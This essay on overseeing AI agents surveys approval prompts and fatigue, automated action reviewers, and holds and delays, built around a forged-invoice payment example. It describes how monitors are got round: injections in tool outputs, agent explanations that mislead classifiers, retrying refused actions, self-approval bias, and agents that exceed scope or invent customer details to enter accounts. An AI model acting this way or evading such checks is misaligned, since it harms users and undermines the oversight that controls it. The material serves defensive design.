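Confirmation requests often don't show what an action will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 user reports and found 31 in which the request showed a command but not its effect on the user's files. A request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the script contains to run.

Extra detail can also falsely reassure people. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) found that people missed errors in lists of an agent's steps, and that a redesigned display made them more confident, especially when they were wrong. One possible reason was a conspicuous column of green check marks, some next to requirements the agent had not met. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people overseeing agents ran tests and inspected results, but never produced the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect.

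The clerk could easily make the same mistake. A request with green ticks beside the amount, the order number and the merchant's name would encourage the clerk to approve the payment, although a thief's copy of the invoice would earn the same ticks. A better one would direct attention to the account:

```
HELD: payment of €18,400 to the timber merchant

New account:      ends in 4471, never paid before
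Usual account:    ends in 0926, paid 36 times
Source of change: invoice received by email today at 09:30
If this is wrong: the firm may not get the money back

Before approving, call the merchant on the number in the signed contract.
Do not use a number from the invoice or the email.
Who confirmed the new account? ______________

[Approve this payment]  [Cancel this payment]  [Cancel and block this account]

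If nobody answers by 15:00, the system will cancel the payment.
```

The hold program should take these facts from the firm's own records and the saved tool call, because a hijacked agent could write a reassuring summary. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that researchers at Google DeepMind anticipate attacks of this kind, and attacks meant to wear reviewers down. The form has two cancel buttons because Salerno and colleagues recommend letting people reject either one action alone or the whole approach along with it. The blank line is there because the clerk can't fill it in honestly without making the call. No study has tested this form, so the firm would need to trial it before relying on it.

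### The test with 1,053 people

Anthropic published the largest of these experiments in August 2026, when it announced that automatic review would become the default in Claude Code. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to do coding work in a prepared environment. The testers knew they were in an evaluation, but not which behaviour it measured. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced one ordinary permission prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so no dangerous command ran.

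The testers blocked 143 of the commands (13.6%), while Anthropic's automatic classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, which is enough to work out the full results.

| | Tester blocked | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

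The testers rarely caught commands that the classifier missed. They blocked only six of the 116 commands it allowed, so using both checks would have stopped 943 commands instead of 937.

The testers also blocked fewer dangerous commands as a session went on, from about 17% early to only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed the same. The likely cause is approval fatigue, in which people stop paying attention to what they are approving. But Anthropic does not say how it chose when to show the dangerous command, and the testers who got through 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest. Fatigue also can't explain most of the misses, because testers approved about five in six dangerous commands even early on. Some may have already been in the habit of approving prompts without paying attention from their everyday work.

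The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had nothing to lose if a command deleted something. A developer whose own database was at risk might have read more carefully, but people who know they are being evaluated may also take more care than usual. Anthropic gives no false-alarm rate for the testers or the classifier, which matters because a classifier that blocked every command would have scored 100%. The company was also justifying a change to its own product. None of this seems likely to account for a gap of 75 percentage points, but 13.6% is a poor guide to how well an accounts clerk would check a payment.

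### Approval in everyday use

Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts. Anthropic put the figure at 93% in an earlier post. Most commands are harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. If only 3% of prompts deserved to be refused, a perfect reviewer would also approve 97%.

Anthropic's stronger evidence is the contrast with plans. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents, which suggests that they read them and have opinions about them. It doesn't show that they would notice a dangerous plan, because a user may reject a safe one to have the work done another way.

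Developers' own accounts also suggest that they pay less attention to actions than to code. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review. The figure for other developers was 67%, which is not reliably different. Knowing about the dangers didn't seem to help. Of the developers who knew of security incidents or bad practices involving agents, 70% often approved actions this way, compared with 43% of those who knew of none.

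Developers who inspected diffs (line-by-line lists of changes) were more careful about several types of action, including destructive commands. Wu and colleagues suggest that a diff gives people something concrete to check. All these answers are self-reported, and the sample was not meant to represent developers in general.

Other users avoid the prompts altogether. According to Anthropic, 62% of users have at some point turned off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* found automatic approval in 80 of its 290 reports, some of them from users who would otherwise have faced hundreds of prompts per session. Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue instead of a settled preference. A system that turned them into allow rules could permanently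 permit actions that the user approved without paying attention.

Anthropic also looked for actual harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged, using only accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model graded each session for the severity of any harm and for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm meant a score of at least 7 out of 10, the level of deleting rows from a live company database. Among flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with automatic review.

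This comparison is weaker than the experiment because users were not randomly assigned to the two modes, and those who chose manual approval may have been doing riskier work. The percentages also depend on what the safety system flagged. If it flagged more harmless sessions under automatic review, that mode would show a lower share of serious harm even if both were equally safe. Some harmful commands in the manual sessions may also have run under a broad allow rule without anyone seeing them. The figures are consistent with the experiment, but they don't show how much harm manual approval lets through.

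Despite these results, Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live infrastructure themselves. The earlier post also says automatic review does not replace "careful human review" of such systems. This advice is reasonable if carefully reviewing one important change is very different from clicking "approve" for the fiftieth time, but neither set of figures measures that difference.

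### Whether rare holds get more attention

The building firm's clerk might see one held payment a week, with a clear explanation of what is wrong. One would expect this clerk to take more care than a developer who answers prompts all day. No study seems to have spent weeks or months following people who receive only occasional holds, so the evidence for keeping holds rare is indirect.

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, came closest to testing the effect of the number of prompts. In the study, 113 people without software backgrounds supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. One group was asked to approve each of the 18 actions. For a second group, a model let eight harmless actions run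 and asked about the other ten, including all seven unrequested ones.

The group with fewer prompts was no stricter. It approved 46.1% of the unrequested actions, compared with 40.3% in the group that saw every action, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The group with fewer prompts spent about 12 seconds on each one, compared with about 8 in the other group, but this may only be because the remaining prompts were harder.

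A third group set rules in advance for four kinds of action, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved 66.8% of the unrequested actions they were asked about. They felt as much in control as the other groups, although their system blocked the fewest unrequested actions. Choosing "ask" therefore leaves the decision to the user's later judgement, which may be no stricter.

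Yan's experiment is a limited test of rare holds. People saw ten prompts in about two minutes, so the prompts were frequent, and people hardly had time to tire of them. The stakes were also imaginary, and some users might have welcomed the extra actions. For example, 88% of the first group let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight when asked.

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) simulates the trade-off and finds that asking a reviewer about more actions helps up to a point, after which fatigue outweighs the benefit. The simulation assumes this fatigue, however, and the paper calls for a study with real reviewers to measure it.

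The experiments suggest that a person's role may matter as much as the number of prompts. Anthropic's testers, who were busy coding when the dangerous command appeared, blocked it 13.6% of the time. Hossain and colleagues' volunteers, whose only task was to review requests, blocked 45% of the harmful ones even with the simplest interface. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the requests were very different and half of those the volunteers saw were harmful. Still, the difference is a reason for the firm to send held payments to somebody who has set aside time to check them, instead of interrupting whoever is using the agent.

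Making holds rare also gives reviewers less practice. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described as an irony of automation that the more a machine does, the less practice people get, and the less prepared they are when they have to step in. A clerk who stops handling invoices will gradually forget which suppliers the firm uses and what their bills normally look like, and that knowledge is part of what made the clerk's judgement useful. Mitchell and colleagues, who apply Bainbridge's point to agents, recommend rotating reviewers and keeping their skills in use. The firm could have the clerk process a few invoices by hand each week. It could also borrow Anthropic's method and occasionally insert fake requests to see how many the clerk catches.

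### Forced pauses and second approvers

If people approve too quickly, the system could make them wait. Srinivasan and Thomason (2025), in *Adjust for Trust*, tested this on people answering science questions, first alone and then with advice from a simulated AI. Whenever a participant's stated trust in the AI was above 8 out of 10, the screen showed the advice but blocked the final answer for ten seconds. The delay reduced the share of wrong advice that people accepted and made their answers more accurate.

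A different ten-second wait had little effect. When trust was low, participants saw the message "AI is thinking" before the advice, which was meant to make them take good advice more seriously. The two waits addressed opposite problems, so they can't be compared cleanly, but participants had nothing to consider during the second one. In a related experiment, Srinivasan and Thomason showed participants reasons the AI might be wrong. This helped more when done only at moments of high trust than when done every time, which somewhat supports saving such interruptions for when they matter.

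Other results are less encouraging. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of 373 people making psychiatric risk decisions, in which three ways of forcing them to think first all failed to reduce the bias from AI recommendations. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) notes that the most effective methods are often the ones people find most frustrating. Taking longer doesn't guarantee a better decision either. In *Raising the Stakes* (2025), people with more to lose deliberated for longer but tended to accept wrong advice more often.

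All of these studies concern advice, and there appears to be no published test of a forced pause before someone approves an agent's action. For the timber merchant's payment, looking at the screen for ten more seconds would not tell the clerk who owns the account, so the pause would help only if the clerk used it to check by phone.

The firm could also require two people to approve a large payment. Half of the developers surveyed by Wu and colleagues said they required additional human review for high-risk changes, but the survey did not measure whether this caught more mistakes, and none of the experiments above included a second approver. A second click would probably not be enough. If two of Anthropic's testers had judged each command independently, and either could block it, they would have stopped about 25% of the commands instead of 13.6%. In practice, the gain might be smaller, because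 both would see the same prompt and each might rely on the other. Giving them different jobs would probably be more useful. For example, one could call the merchant while the other asks the bank whose name is on the account.

### Approving a plan or an action

Users reject plans far more often than single commands, which may be a reason to ask for approval only once, at the start. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) compared the two levels of review. In the study, 248 people used an AI assistant for six simulated tasks, such as exchanging currency and paying a credit card bill. Some participants could edit the assistant's plan, some could approve or correct each action, some could do both and some could do neither.

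The assistant's plans were flawed in three of the tasks, but participants mostly trusted them. Among those who could not edit the plans, 79% to 97% trusted the flawed ones, depending on the task and group. Editing did not reliably help, and in the three tasks where the plan was already correct, it made the plan worse on average. The assistant ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, a very old model, so its mistakes may not resemble those of current agents, but people may well still trust plausible plans as readily.

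Reviewing the plan and reviewing the actions could each catch only certain errors, so neither was better overall. In the currency task, the plan put two transactions into one step and the assistant carried out only one of them. Nobody who could review only the actions got the right result, while 10–13% of those who could edit the plan did. In a travel task, the plan was sound but the assistant often chose an itinerary that didn't match the request. Reviewing the actions raised the success rate from 3–6% to 22–23%.

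Checks partway through a task can save time. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) developed a model in *When Should Users Check?* that places checks where they should minimise the total time spent reviewing and redoing work. In a test with 48 people, 81% preferred these checks to a single one at the end, and tasks took 13.5% less time. The study was about efficiency, so it doesn't show whether such checks prevent more harm.

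The design guide *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (Del Rosario, Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt, 2025) recommends that a person check the plan before the agent starts, and that the agent pause again for confirmation before a high-risk action such as a payment. If the agent fixes its plan before it reads any outside material, a prompt injection can't add a step, but it can still change the information that goes into an existing one.

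At 09:00, the finance manager might approve a plan to read each new invoice, match it to an order and pay it. The plan is sensible, and studying it for longer wouldn't reveal a problem, because the timber merchant's invoice with the new account number doesn't arrive until 09:30.

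## Automated review as the second check

A program or a language model can check each action when the agent proposes it, and it checks the five-hundredth action in the same way as the first. The action waits only until the check finishes. The classifier that outperformed Anthropic's 1,053 testers is one such check, but the commands in that experiment were clearly dangerous, and risky actions in ordinary work are often harder to recognise.

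### A fast filter and a slower review

In Claude Code's auto mode, the agent can read and search files without waiting for the classifier, which Anthropic described in March 2026. It can also edit files inside the project folder without waiting, because the user can review those edits through version control. Most shell commands, web requests and calls to outside tools have to wait for the classifier.

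The classifier is a language model that works in two stages. In the first, it is instructed to block if in doubt and gives a one-word answer, "yes" to block or "no" to allow. If the answer is "no", the action runs. Otherwise, the model gets the same material again with an instruction to reason carefully before deciding. Most actions are therefore held very briefly, and the few that look suspicious are held slightly longer.

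The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Claude Code removes the agent's own explanations because they could lead the classifier to a bad decision, for example by stating that the user had already approved the action. It also removes tool outputs because prompt injections arrive in them. If a planted file instructs the agent to send passwords to a website, the classifier never receives the file, but it does receive the tool call that would send them.

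Anthropic also tried giving the classifier other combinations of inputs. The classifier did worse on overeager actions when it saw the agent's explanations and the tool results. When it saw only the tool calls, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things the user had plainly asked for.

However, the classifier can't trace where a detail came from. For the timber merchant's invoice, it would receive a tool call with an account number and the manager's instruction to pay the invoices. It would not receive the invoice itself, so it couldn't detect that the number came from an email attachment.

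Anthropic has since added some facts that don't come from the agent. According to Anthropic's current documentation, *Permission modes*, Claude Code itself checks for unsaved work before a command that could discard it, and passes the result to the classifier. A company can also attach its own notes to a tool's results. The building firm could use one to report that it has never paid this account.

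### False alarms and misses

Anthropic's March figures show what the second stage gains and loses.

| Test set | Error measured | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic staff | False alarms | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overeager actions | Misses | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | Misses | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage examines only actions that the first has flagged, so it can remove false alarms but can't catch anything the first missed. If nearly all the 10,000 real calls were harmless, the second stage released about 810 that the first would have blocked and left about 40 blocked. If ten calls in 10,000 were dangerous, then at the rates in the table, the second stage would let through roughly one more of them than the first stage alone.

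That is a reasonable trade for a programmer who would otherwise face hundreds of needless refusals. It is less attractive for large payments, where one miss could cost more than many false alarms. The firm could use only the cautious first stage for those payments and send whatever it flags to a clerk.

The 17% miss rate is imprecise because it comes from about nine misses out of 52 actions, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. Anthropic also drew the 52 actions from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or somebody had flagged it afterwards. The sample therefore leaves out overeager actions that nobody noticed, which the classifier might also find harder to catch.

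In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier mistook a related instruction for permission. For example, a user might ask the agent to "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed set of code changes), and the agent might force-push, overwriting the history of a shared project. The request concerns the same code but doesn't authorise overwriting anything. Similarly, an instruction to "pay the invoices" doesn't authorise paying a new bank account.

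Anthropic tried to correct this by rewording the classifier's instructions, but every rewording did more harm than good. The current documentation requires the user to name both the action and the detail that makes it dangerous. For example, "You can force-push" is not enough unless the user also names the branch. An approval normally covers only one action. Anthropic does not appear to have published a newer miss rate for real overeager actions, so it is unclear how well the classifier applies these rules.

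Apollo Research's *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026) describes a later test of deliberate attacks. Apollo, which tests AI systems for safety, inserted harmful actions into recordings of real coding sessions. Anthropic then strengthened the classifier, mainly by giving it more information about its surroundings, such as whether a code repository is public. In August, Anthropic reported that the classifier's miss rate had fallen from 12% to 7% when Apollo tested it again.

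Those percentages combine attacks that Apollo had shown to Anthropic with others it had withheld. The classifier improved on the withheld attacks too, catching about half of those it had previously missed and missing about 2% of those it had previously caught. But the 7% can't replace the 17%, because the 7% comes from synthetic attacks and the 17% from real overeagerness.

How much automated review helps also depends on the agent. In a prompt-injection test that Anthropic commissioned from an outside company, Trajectory Labs, none of the 720 attempts succeeded against Anthropic's newest models in auto mode. But only 0.09% succeeded with the checks switched off, so the classifier had almost no successful attacks to prevent. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, automatic review reduced successful attacks from 19.03% to 5.83%.

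### Limits that the user never stated

An independent test produced much worse results. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) studied the reviewers in the coding agents Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Qwen Code. The agents did 128 routine jobs, such as deleting old files or restarting services, and an answer key listed what each job was allowed to touch. Claude Code's reviewer approved 54% of the actions that went beyond those limits, Codex's approved 93% and Qwen Code's approved 80%. The reviewers also blocked between 10% and 37% of permitted actions, and the test found no reliable sign that they could tell permitted actions from forbidden ones.

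The reviewers often had no way to know the limits on what the agent could do. In one job, the user asked the agent to delete old experiment files for a range of tickets. The answer key allowed it to delete only the user's own files, but the request didn't mention this. Of the 143 actions that exceeded the limits, 132 broke a rule that appeared in neither the request nor the tool results. Yang and colleagues then added a sentence stating the limits and had the reviewers judge the same actions again.

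| Reviewer | Misses, original request | Misses, limits stated | False alarms, original request | False alarms, limits stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

These are close to best-case results, because the added sentences contained the rules behind the answer key. They still show that much of the problem came from the instructions. Using a stronger reviewing model did not substitute for better instructions, and Codex's misses rose from 77 to 82 out of 84. Claude Code's misses fell from 10 to 1 out of 24, but only because the stronger model refused to answer in the second stage, and Claude Code blocks an action when it gets no verdict.

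Clear limits also changed what the agents tried to do. In 384 new runs with the limits stated, no agent proposed an action outside them. The building firm might therefore gain more from telling its agent to "pay invoices only to accounts already on the supplier list" than from buying a better reviewer. It would still need a check in case a prompt injection led the agent to ignore the instruction.

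### What follows a refusal

When the reviewer refuses an action, the agent looks for a safer way to do the task, such as deleting one named file instead of a whole folder. This makes false alarms tolerable, since most only make the agent try again and don't interrupt the user.

After three refusals in a row or twenty in a session, auto mode pauses and the user has to approve actions again. If nobody was there to approve them, the March version ended the run. According to the current documentation, the blocked action doesn't run but the agent keeps working. This allows the rest of an overnight job to continue, but it also allows a hijacked agent to keep trying.

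OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes similar limits for Codex, which interrupts the agent after three refusals in a row or ten in the last fifty reviews. A user can approve one exact action for a single retry, but the reviewer checks it again and can still refuse.

Limits on refusals matter because a reviewer may not give the same answer twice. In tests by Yang and colleagues, Claude Code's reviewer judged the same 24 forbidden actions on three occasions and missed 13, 10 and 16 of them. If a dangerous action had a 17% chance of getting through on each independent attempt, it would have a 43% chance of getting through within three attempts and 98% within twenty. Real attempts aren't independent, so these figures probably exaggerate the risk, but a system should treat repeated attempts as a reason for suspicion, which greylisting does not do.

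### Checks with fixed rules

Some checks need no language model. Althoubi (2026), in *Look Before You Leap*, tested a program that checks shell commands before they run. It confirms that the command is complete and correctly written, that the tool exists on the machine, and that the tool accepts the options given. This takes about 2.55 milliseconds per command once the program has stored the tool's list of options.

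On a set of 9,930 commands, the program caught 95.8% of the invalid ones and wrongly rejected 10.0% of the valid ones. All the false alarms came from options that the tools accept but that the program hadn't found in their help texts. The other two checks raised no false alarms and caught half of the errors. They caught half because Althoubi built the test with equal numbers of four kinds of error, and these checks catch two of those kinds every time. Real agents may make a different mix of mistakes.

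Althoubi also tested file edits, which matter for holds because a file can change while an edit waits. An edit that replaces lines 40 to 52 will overwrite the wrong text if somebody first adds a line above them. When edits relied on line numbers, a one-line shift silently corrupted 99.1% of files. A safer program searched for the surrounding text and rejected the edit if the match was doubtful. It misplaced one edit in 8,320 trials.

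These checks show whether an action is valid, but not whether anyone wants it. A correctly written command to delete the firm's accounts would pass, and so would the payment to the new account if the account number had the right format.

JevAct, the system that *Think Before You Act* compared with a placebo, goes further by checking company policy. Before the agent starts work, a language model turns the written policy into code and a list of yes/no questions. When the agent tries to cancel a flight, the code works out dates and amounts from the booking records. A separate, smaller model answers questions that depend on the conversation, such as whether the customer asked to cancel. JevAct treats an answer as "no" only if that model gives "yes" a probability of 5% or less.

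In a single trial, JevAct raised GPT-4.1's success rate on airline tasks from 50% to 72%, while the code alone reached 68% and the questions alone reached 57.1%. The gap between 68% and 72% is only two of the 50 tasks, so most of the benefit may have come from the code. JevAct also helped all eight agents tested on telecom tasks, although *Think Before You Act* reports that the gain disappeared when a different model played the customer.

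A policy check can catch only policy violations. Of 101 incorrect calls in the development data, 42 passed all of JevAct's questions because the agent had followed the airline's rules but not the customer's request. JevAct also runs the next proposal unchecked once the agent has used up its two revisions. This keeps the conversation from getting stuck, but a payment system should cancel the action or ask a person instead.

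### Running the command first

The text of a command may not show what it will do. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "make clean", a common command for removing temporary files. What it deletes depends on a file in the project, so the same command could remove temporary files in one project and all the source code in another.

The Caper system saves a copy of the agent's workspace and runs the command inside a sealed container. It records which files changed, which secrets the command read and which network connections it attempted. A language model compares this record with the user's request. If the model approves, Caper keeps the changes. Otherwise, Caper restores the saved copy and tells the agent why.

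Caper's advantage over the six rival systems was largest when a harmless-looking command called a tool containing harmful code. Harm occurred in 7.8% of 102 such tasks with Caper and in at least 35.3% with each rival. Each task also had a safe version with the same request and command but a harmless tool, and Caper blocked only 1.0% of these. On a broader set of 682 tasks, harm occurred in 6.7% with Caper and at least 14.8% with its rivals. The advantage on the hidden-harm tasks is partly due to the test's design, since a reviewer that reads only the request and command can't distinguish a dangerous task from its safe version.

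This kind of trial works only for effects that stay inside the container. Caper can report and block an attempt to contact a bank, but it can't try out a payment.

### A model that checks its own work

Tang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge*, used the same language model as both agent and reviewer. The reviewer could still catch the agent's mistakes because the models were much better at recognising risks than at avoiding them. They recognised the risk more than 98% of the time when asked about a short description of a dangerous situation, and in 60% to 88% of cases when shown a full record of an agent's actions. When they had to act in the same situations themselves, they behaved safely in only 5% to 26% of cases.

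Tang and colleagues had the reviewing model summarise what the agent was doing, then judge the summary in a separate step. In one example, the agent was about to send someone private financial data. Without a summary, the reviewer flagged the dates as possibly wrong, but with one it flagged that the user had never agreed to share the data.

The average share of safe runs across eight models rose from 14% to 69%. Safety instructions alone raised it to 45%, so the reviewer and its summaries added about 24 percentage points. The models are now old. The 328 test cases came from runs in which agents had already behaved dangerously, which partly explains the low starting point. Another language model classified the runs as safe or unsafe.

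So a model can catch some of its own mistakes when it answers a different question, but it may still be too lenient if it knows the work is its own. *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) found that models rated actions as safer when they believed the actions were their own. In one test, this bias made a model five times more likely to approve a code change that followed a prompt injection. The effect was strongest when the model had just produced the action, so a reviewer should at least start with a fresh context instead of seeing the action as a continuation of its own work.

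### What checking costs

Checks can also use time and money without improving the result. *The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested two small models on simulated customer service for an airline and a shop. In the versions with a verifier, the same model planned each step, proposed an action and then reviewed it. One verifier also received the company's written rules.

| Model and tasks | Completed, no verifier | Completed, verifier | Completed, verifier with rules |
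|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% | 25.3% | 23.3% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, shop | 21.2% | 20.0% | 21.5% |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% | 26.0% | 25.3% |
| GLM-4-9B, shop | 4.9% | 5.5% | 5.5% |

With the verifier, the task completion rate fell by at most 3.4 percentage points, and it rose slightly in five of the eight comparisons. The clearer drawback was extra computing, since the checked versions processed 2.0 to 2.8 times as much text, though some of this came from the added planning step.

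This extra work achieved little, as the share of tasks completed without breaking a rule never exceeded 5.3%. Sah and colleagues attribute this to the agents' poor recovery after a rejection, but the agents failed most tasks even without one. They completed 21.3% of tasks when nothing went wrong, 18.7% with only a verifier rejection, 13.1% with only a tool error, and 7.7% with both.

The paper also reports that the verifier intercepted up to 94.1% of rule-breaking proposals, which is hard to reconcile with how few tasks ended safely. The system ran an agent's last proposal after three rejections in a row, but this happened in only 28 runs, so the verifier must have let through many of the violations that a later audit counted. Most of these violations involved invented details. In one run without a verifier, a customer was reluctant to give identifying information, so the agent searched for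 "John Doe" at postcode 12345 and got into an account.

Larger agents probably recover better from refusals. In its own use of Codex, OpenAI found that the agent reached an acceptable solution after more than half of them.

### Which checks bring new information

A second check is most useful when it has facts that the agent lacked or failed to use. The table applies this to the €18,400 payment.

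| Check | What it adds to the agent's judgement | Would it stop the payment? |
|---|---|---|
| Althoubi's program | Whether the action is valid | No, if the account number has the right format |
| Anthropic's classifier | A fresh reading of the user's instructions, plus a few facts from the software | Perhaps, if the firm adds a note that the account is new |
| JevAct | Facts worked out by code from the records | Yes, if the policy has a rule about new accounts |
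| Caper | The observed effects of a command | No, because it can't test a bank payment |
| The agent's own model | A separate judgement of the same material | Perhaps, but it has no evidence about who owns the account |
| A query to the bank | The name of the account holder | Yes, if the name doesn't match the merchant's |

Yang and colleagues found that giving reviewers the tool results helped only when the reviewers also knew the limits. The results reduced average misses from 9% to 2% when the limits were stated, but misses went from 58% to 62% when they were not. A reviewer that learns who owns a file still needs to know whether ownership matters. The firm should likewise combine the bank's answer with a rule, such as "never pay an account whose holder's name differs from the supplier's".

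### The few cases left for people

Automated review can greatly reduce the number of requests that reach a person. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, illustrate this with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's own use of Codex. Of these, 9,280 ran inside a sandbox, a restricted area where the agent can work without approval. Manual approval would have interrupted the user for each of the other 720, but the automated reviewer approved 713 of them. After the seven refusals, the agent found a safer alternative four times and stopped to ask the user three times.

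Those three requests don't include actions the reviewer wrongly approves, because those run without anyone being asked. OpenAI's reviewer caught 90.3% of overeager actions in synthetic tests, so it would have let about one in ten run. Trębacz and colleagues also report that testers misled the reviewer into approving commands, and that it never examines what the agent does inside the sandbox.

If an automated reviewer sends people only the cases it is unsure about, they won't see its confident mistakes. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) studied this approach for judging written answers, found such mistakes, and advises against making any automated judge the "sole arbiter of consequential decisions". A carefully forged invoice is likely to cause a confident mistake because the thief has made it look ordinary.

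The firm should therefore choose a few actions that always go to a person, whatever the reviewer decides. Claude Code allows this through "ask" rules, which require the user's approval even in auto mode. For the invoice agent, a rule could cover the first payment to any new account.

Suppose the agent makes 1,000 harmless calls a week that need review. At Anthropic's 0.4% false-alarm rate, the classifier would block four of them, and the agent might find another way to do two or three of those tasks. The clerk would see the remaining one or two blocked actions that week, as well as the timber merchant's payment.

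## What waiting adds and how long a hold should last

The clerk who receives the held €18,400 payment may settle the matter in ten minutes by phoning the timber merchant. The hold has to last until the clerk has made that call. A longer wait helps only if somebody might learn something new in the meantime and could still stop the payment.

A cancellation window helps only if someone notices a problem and objects before it ends, because otherwise the action runs. Some email programs, for example, hold a sent message for a few seconds so that the sender can take it back. This works because people often notice a missing attachment just after they press "send".

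Greylisting's delay was meant partly to give blocklists time to add spammers, but the spammers were rarely listed in time. Banks, software developers and mail operators also use deliberate waits, which differ in who can learn something during the wait.

### Suspect bank payments

UK banks normally have little time to investigate a payment. RPC's *The Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024 impact assessment* explains that the money must usually reach the recipient's account by the end of the business day after the bank receives the order. This is a problem in authorised push payment fraud, where a fraudster tricks the victim into sending the money. HM Treasury's *The Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024* proposed giving banks more time to investigate such payments, and the change took effect on 30 October 2024.

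A bank can use the extra time only if, by the end of the next business day, it has reasonable grounds to suspect fraud or dishonesty by someone other than the payer. Regulation Tomorrow's *The Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024* (2024) adds that the bank must need the time to make enquiries with the customer or a relevant third party, and must delay no longer than necessary. The limit is four business days from receipt of the order, according to the government's policy note as reproduced on the website of the law firm Addleshaw Goddard. A summary by the law firm CMS, *Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024 (SI 2024/1013)*, describes it as a further 72 hours. The bank must also tell the payer about the delay and is liable to the payer for the cost of the delay, as FIN's *Payment Delay Regulations to take effect on 30 October* (2024) notes.

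The bank can learn something by asking questions, and it can still refuse the order because the money hasn't left. The rule also affects few payments, because the bank can delay one only if it has a reason for suspicion, whereas a greylisting server delays every sender it doesn't know. These descriptions were all written before the rule took effect, so they can't show how much fraud it has prevented.

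If the building firm's bank followed a similar rule, it would probably learn more from the receiving bank than from the firm, where someone might look at the same invoice again.

### New software packages

Most software includes packages, code that other people write and publish in a public registry. Many developers use tools that install new versions automatically. *Package Managers Need to Cool Down* (Nesbitt, 2026) describes how an attacker who takes over a maintainer's account can publish a malicious version and wait for these tools to spread it to thousands of projects.

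In November 2025 William Woodruff argued for "dependency cooldowns", in which developers wait a minimum time after a version's release before installing it. Willison (2025) summarised the reasoning in *21st November 2025*: people usually spot supply-chain attacks within hours, so those who update on the day of release run the greatest risk.

Woodruff's evidence was a list of ten attacks, which *On dependency cooldowns* (insanitybit, 2025) quotes and disputes. Eight of the attacks lasted less than a week, so a one-week wait would have avoided them. Extending the wait to 14 days would have avoided only one more. Woodruff acknowledged that the sample was very small.

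A later attack fits the same pattern. In March 2026, an attacker used a compromised account to publish malicious versions of the package Axios, which gave the attacker remote access to victims' machines (Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026, *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects*). The malicious package was live for about three hours, and the security company Socket flagged it within about six minutes, according to Heffner's *Patch fast let it bake*. Datadog Security Labs' *Dependency cooldowns* concludes that even a one-day wait would have blocked the attack.

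Warnings have not always come so quickly. *Backstabber's Knife Collection* (2020), a review of earlier attacks, found that malicious packages had been available for 209 days on average before anyone publicly reported them. The median was 67 days, so a one-week wait would have ended before most of them were reported. Detection may have improved since then, but the samples also differ. Woodruff's list includes packages such as chalk and xz, which many people use and watch. The package that went unreported longest in the 2020 review, at 1,216 days, was an abandoned one that an attacker had taken over.

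Tanaka and colleagues examined 1,462 popular projects that use Dependabot, a GitHub program that proposes software updates. They found that 135 had adopted its cooldown, which delays those proposals, between July 2025 and April 2026. Of the settings with a general delay, 64.3% used seven days. The study measured how developers use cooldowns, but not how effective they are.

Renovate, an older update tool, introduced a delay in 2019 for a more precise reason. The npm registry lets publishers withdraw a package within 72 hours of its release, which can break the software of anyone who has already adopted it. Waiting 72 hours avoids most of that risk, and waiting longer does little to reduce it further.

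Woodruff's ten attacks happened while many people were updating quickly, and insanitybit objects that we can't infer from them what attackers would do if everyone waited. An attacker could write code that stays harmless for its first month. Paterson, in *Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider*, objects on moral grounds that people who wait rely on others to install the package first and get hacked.

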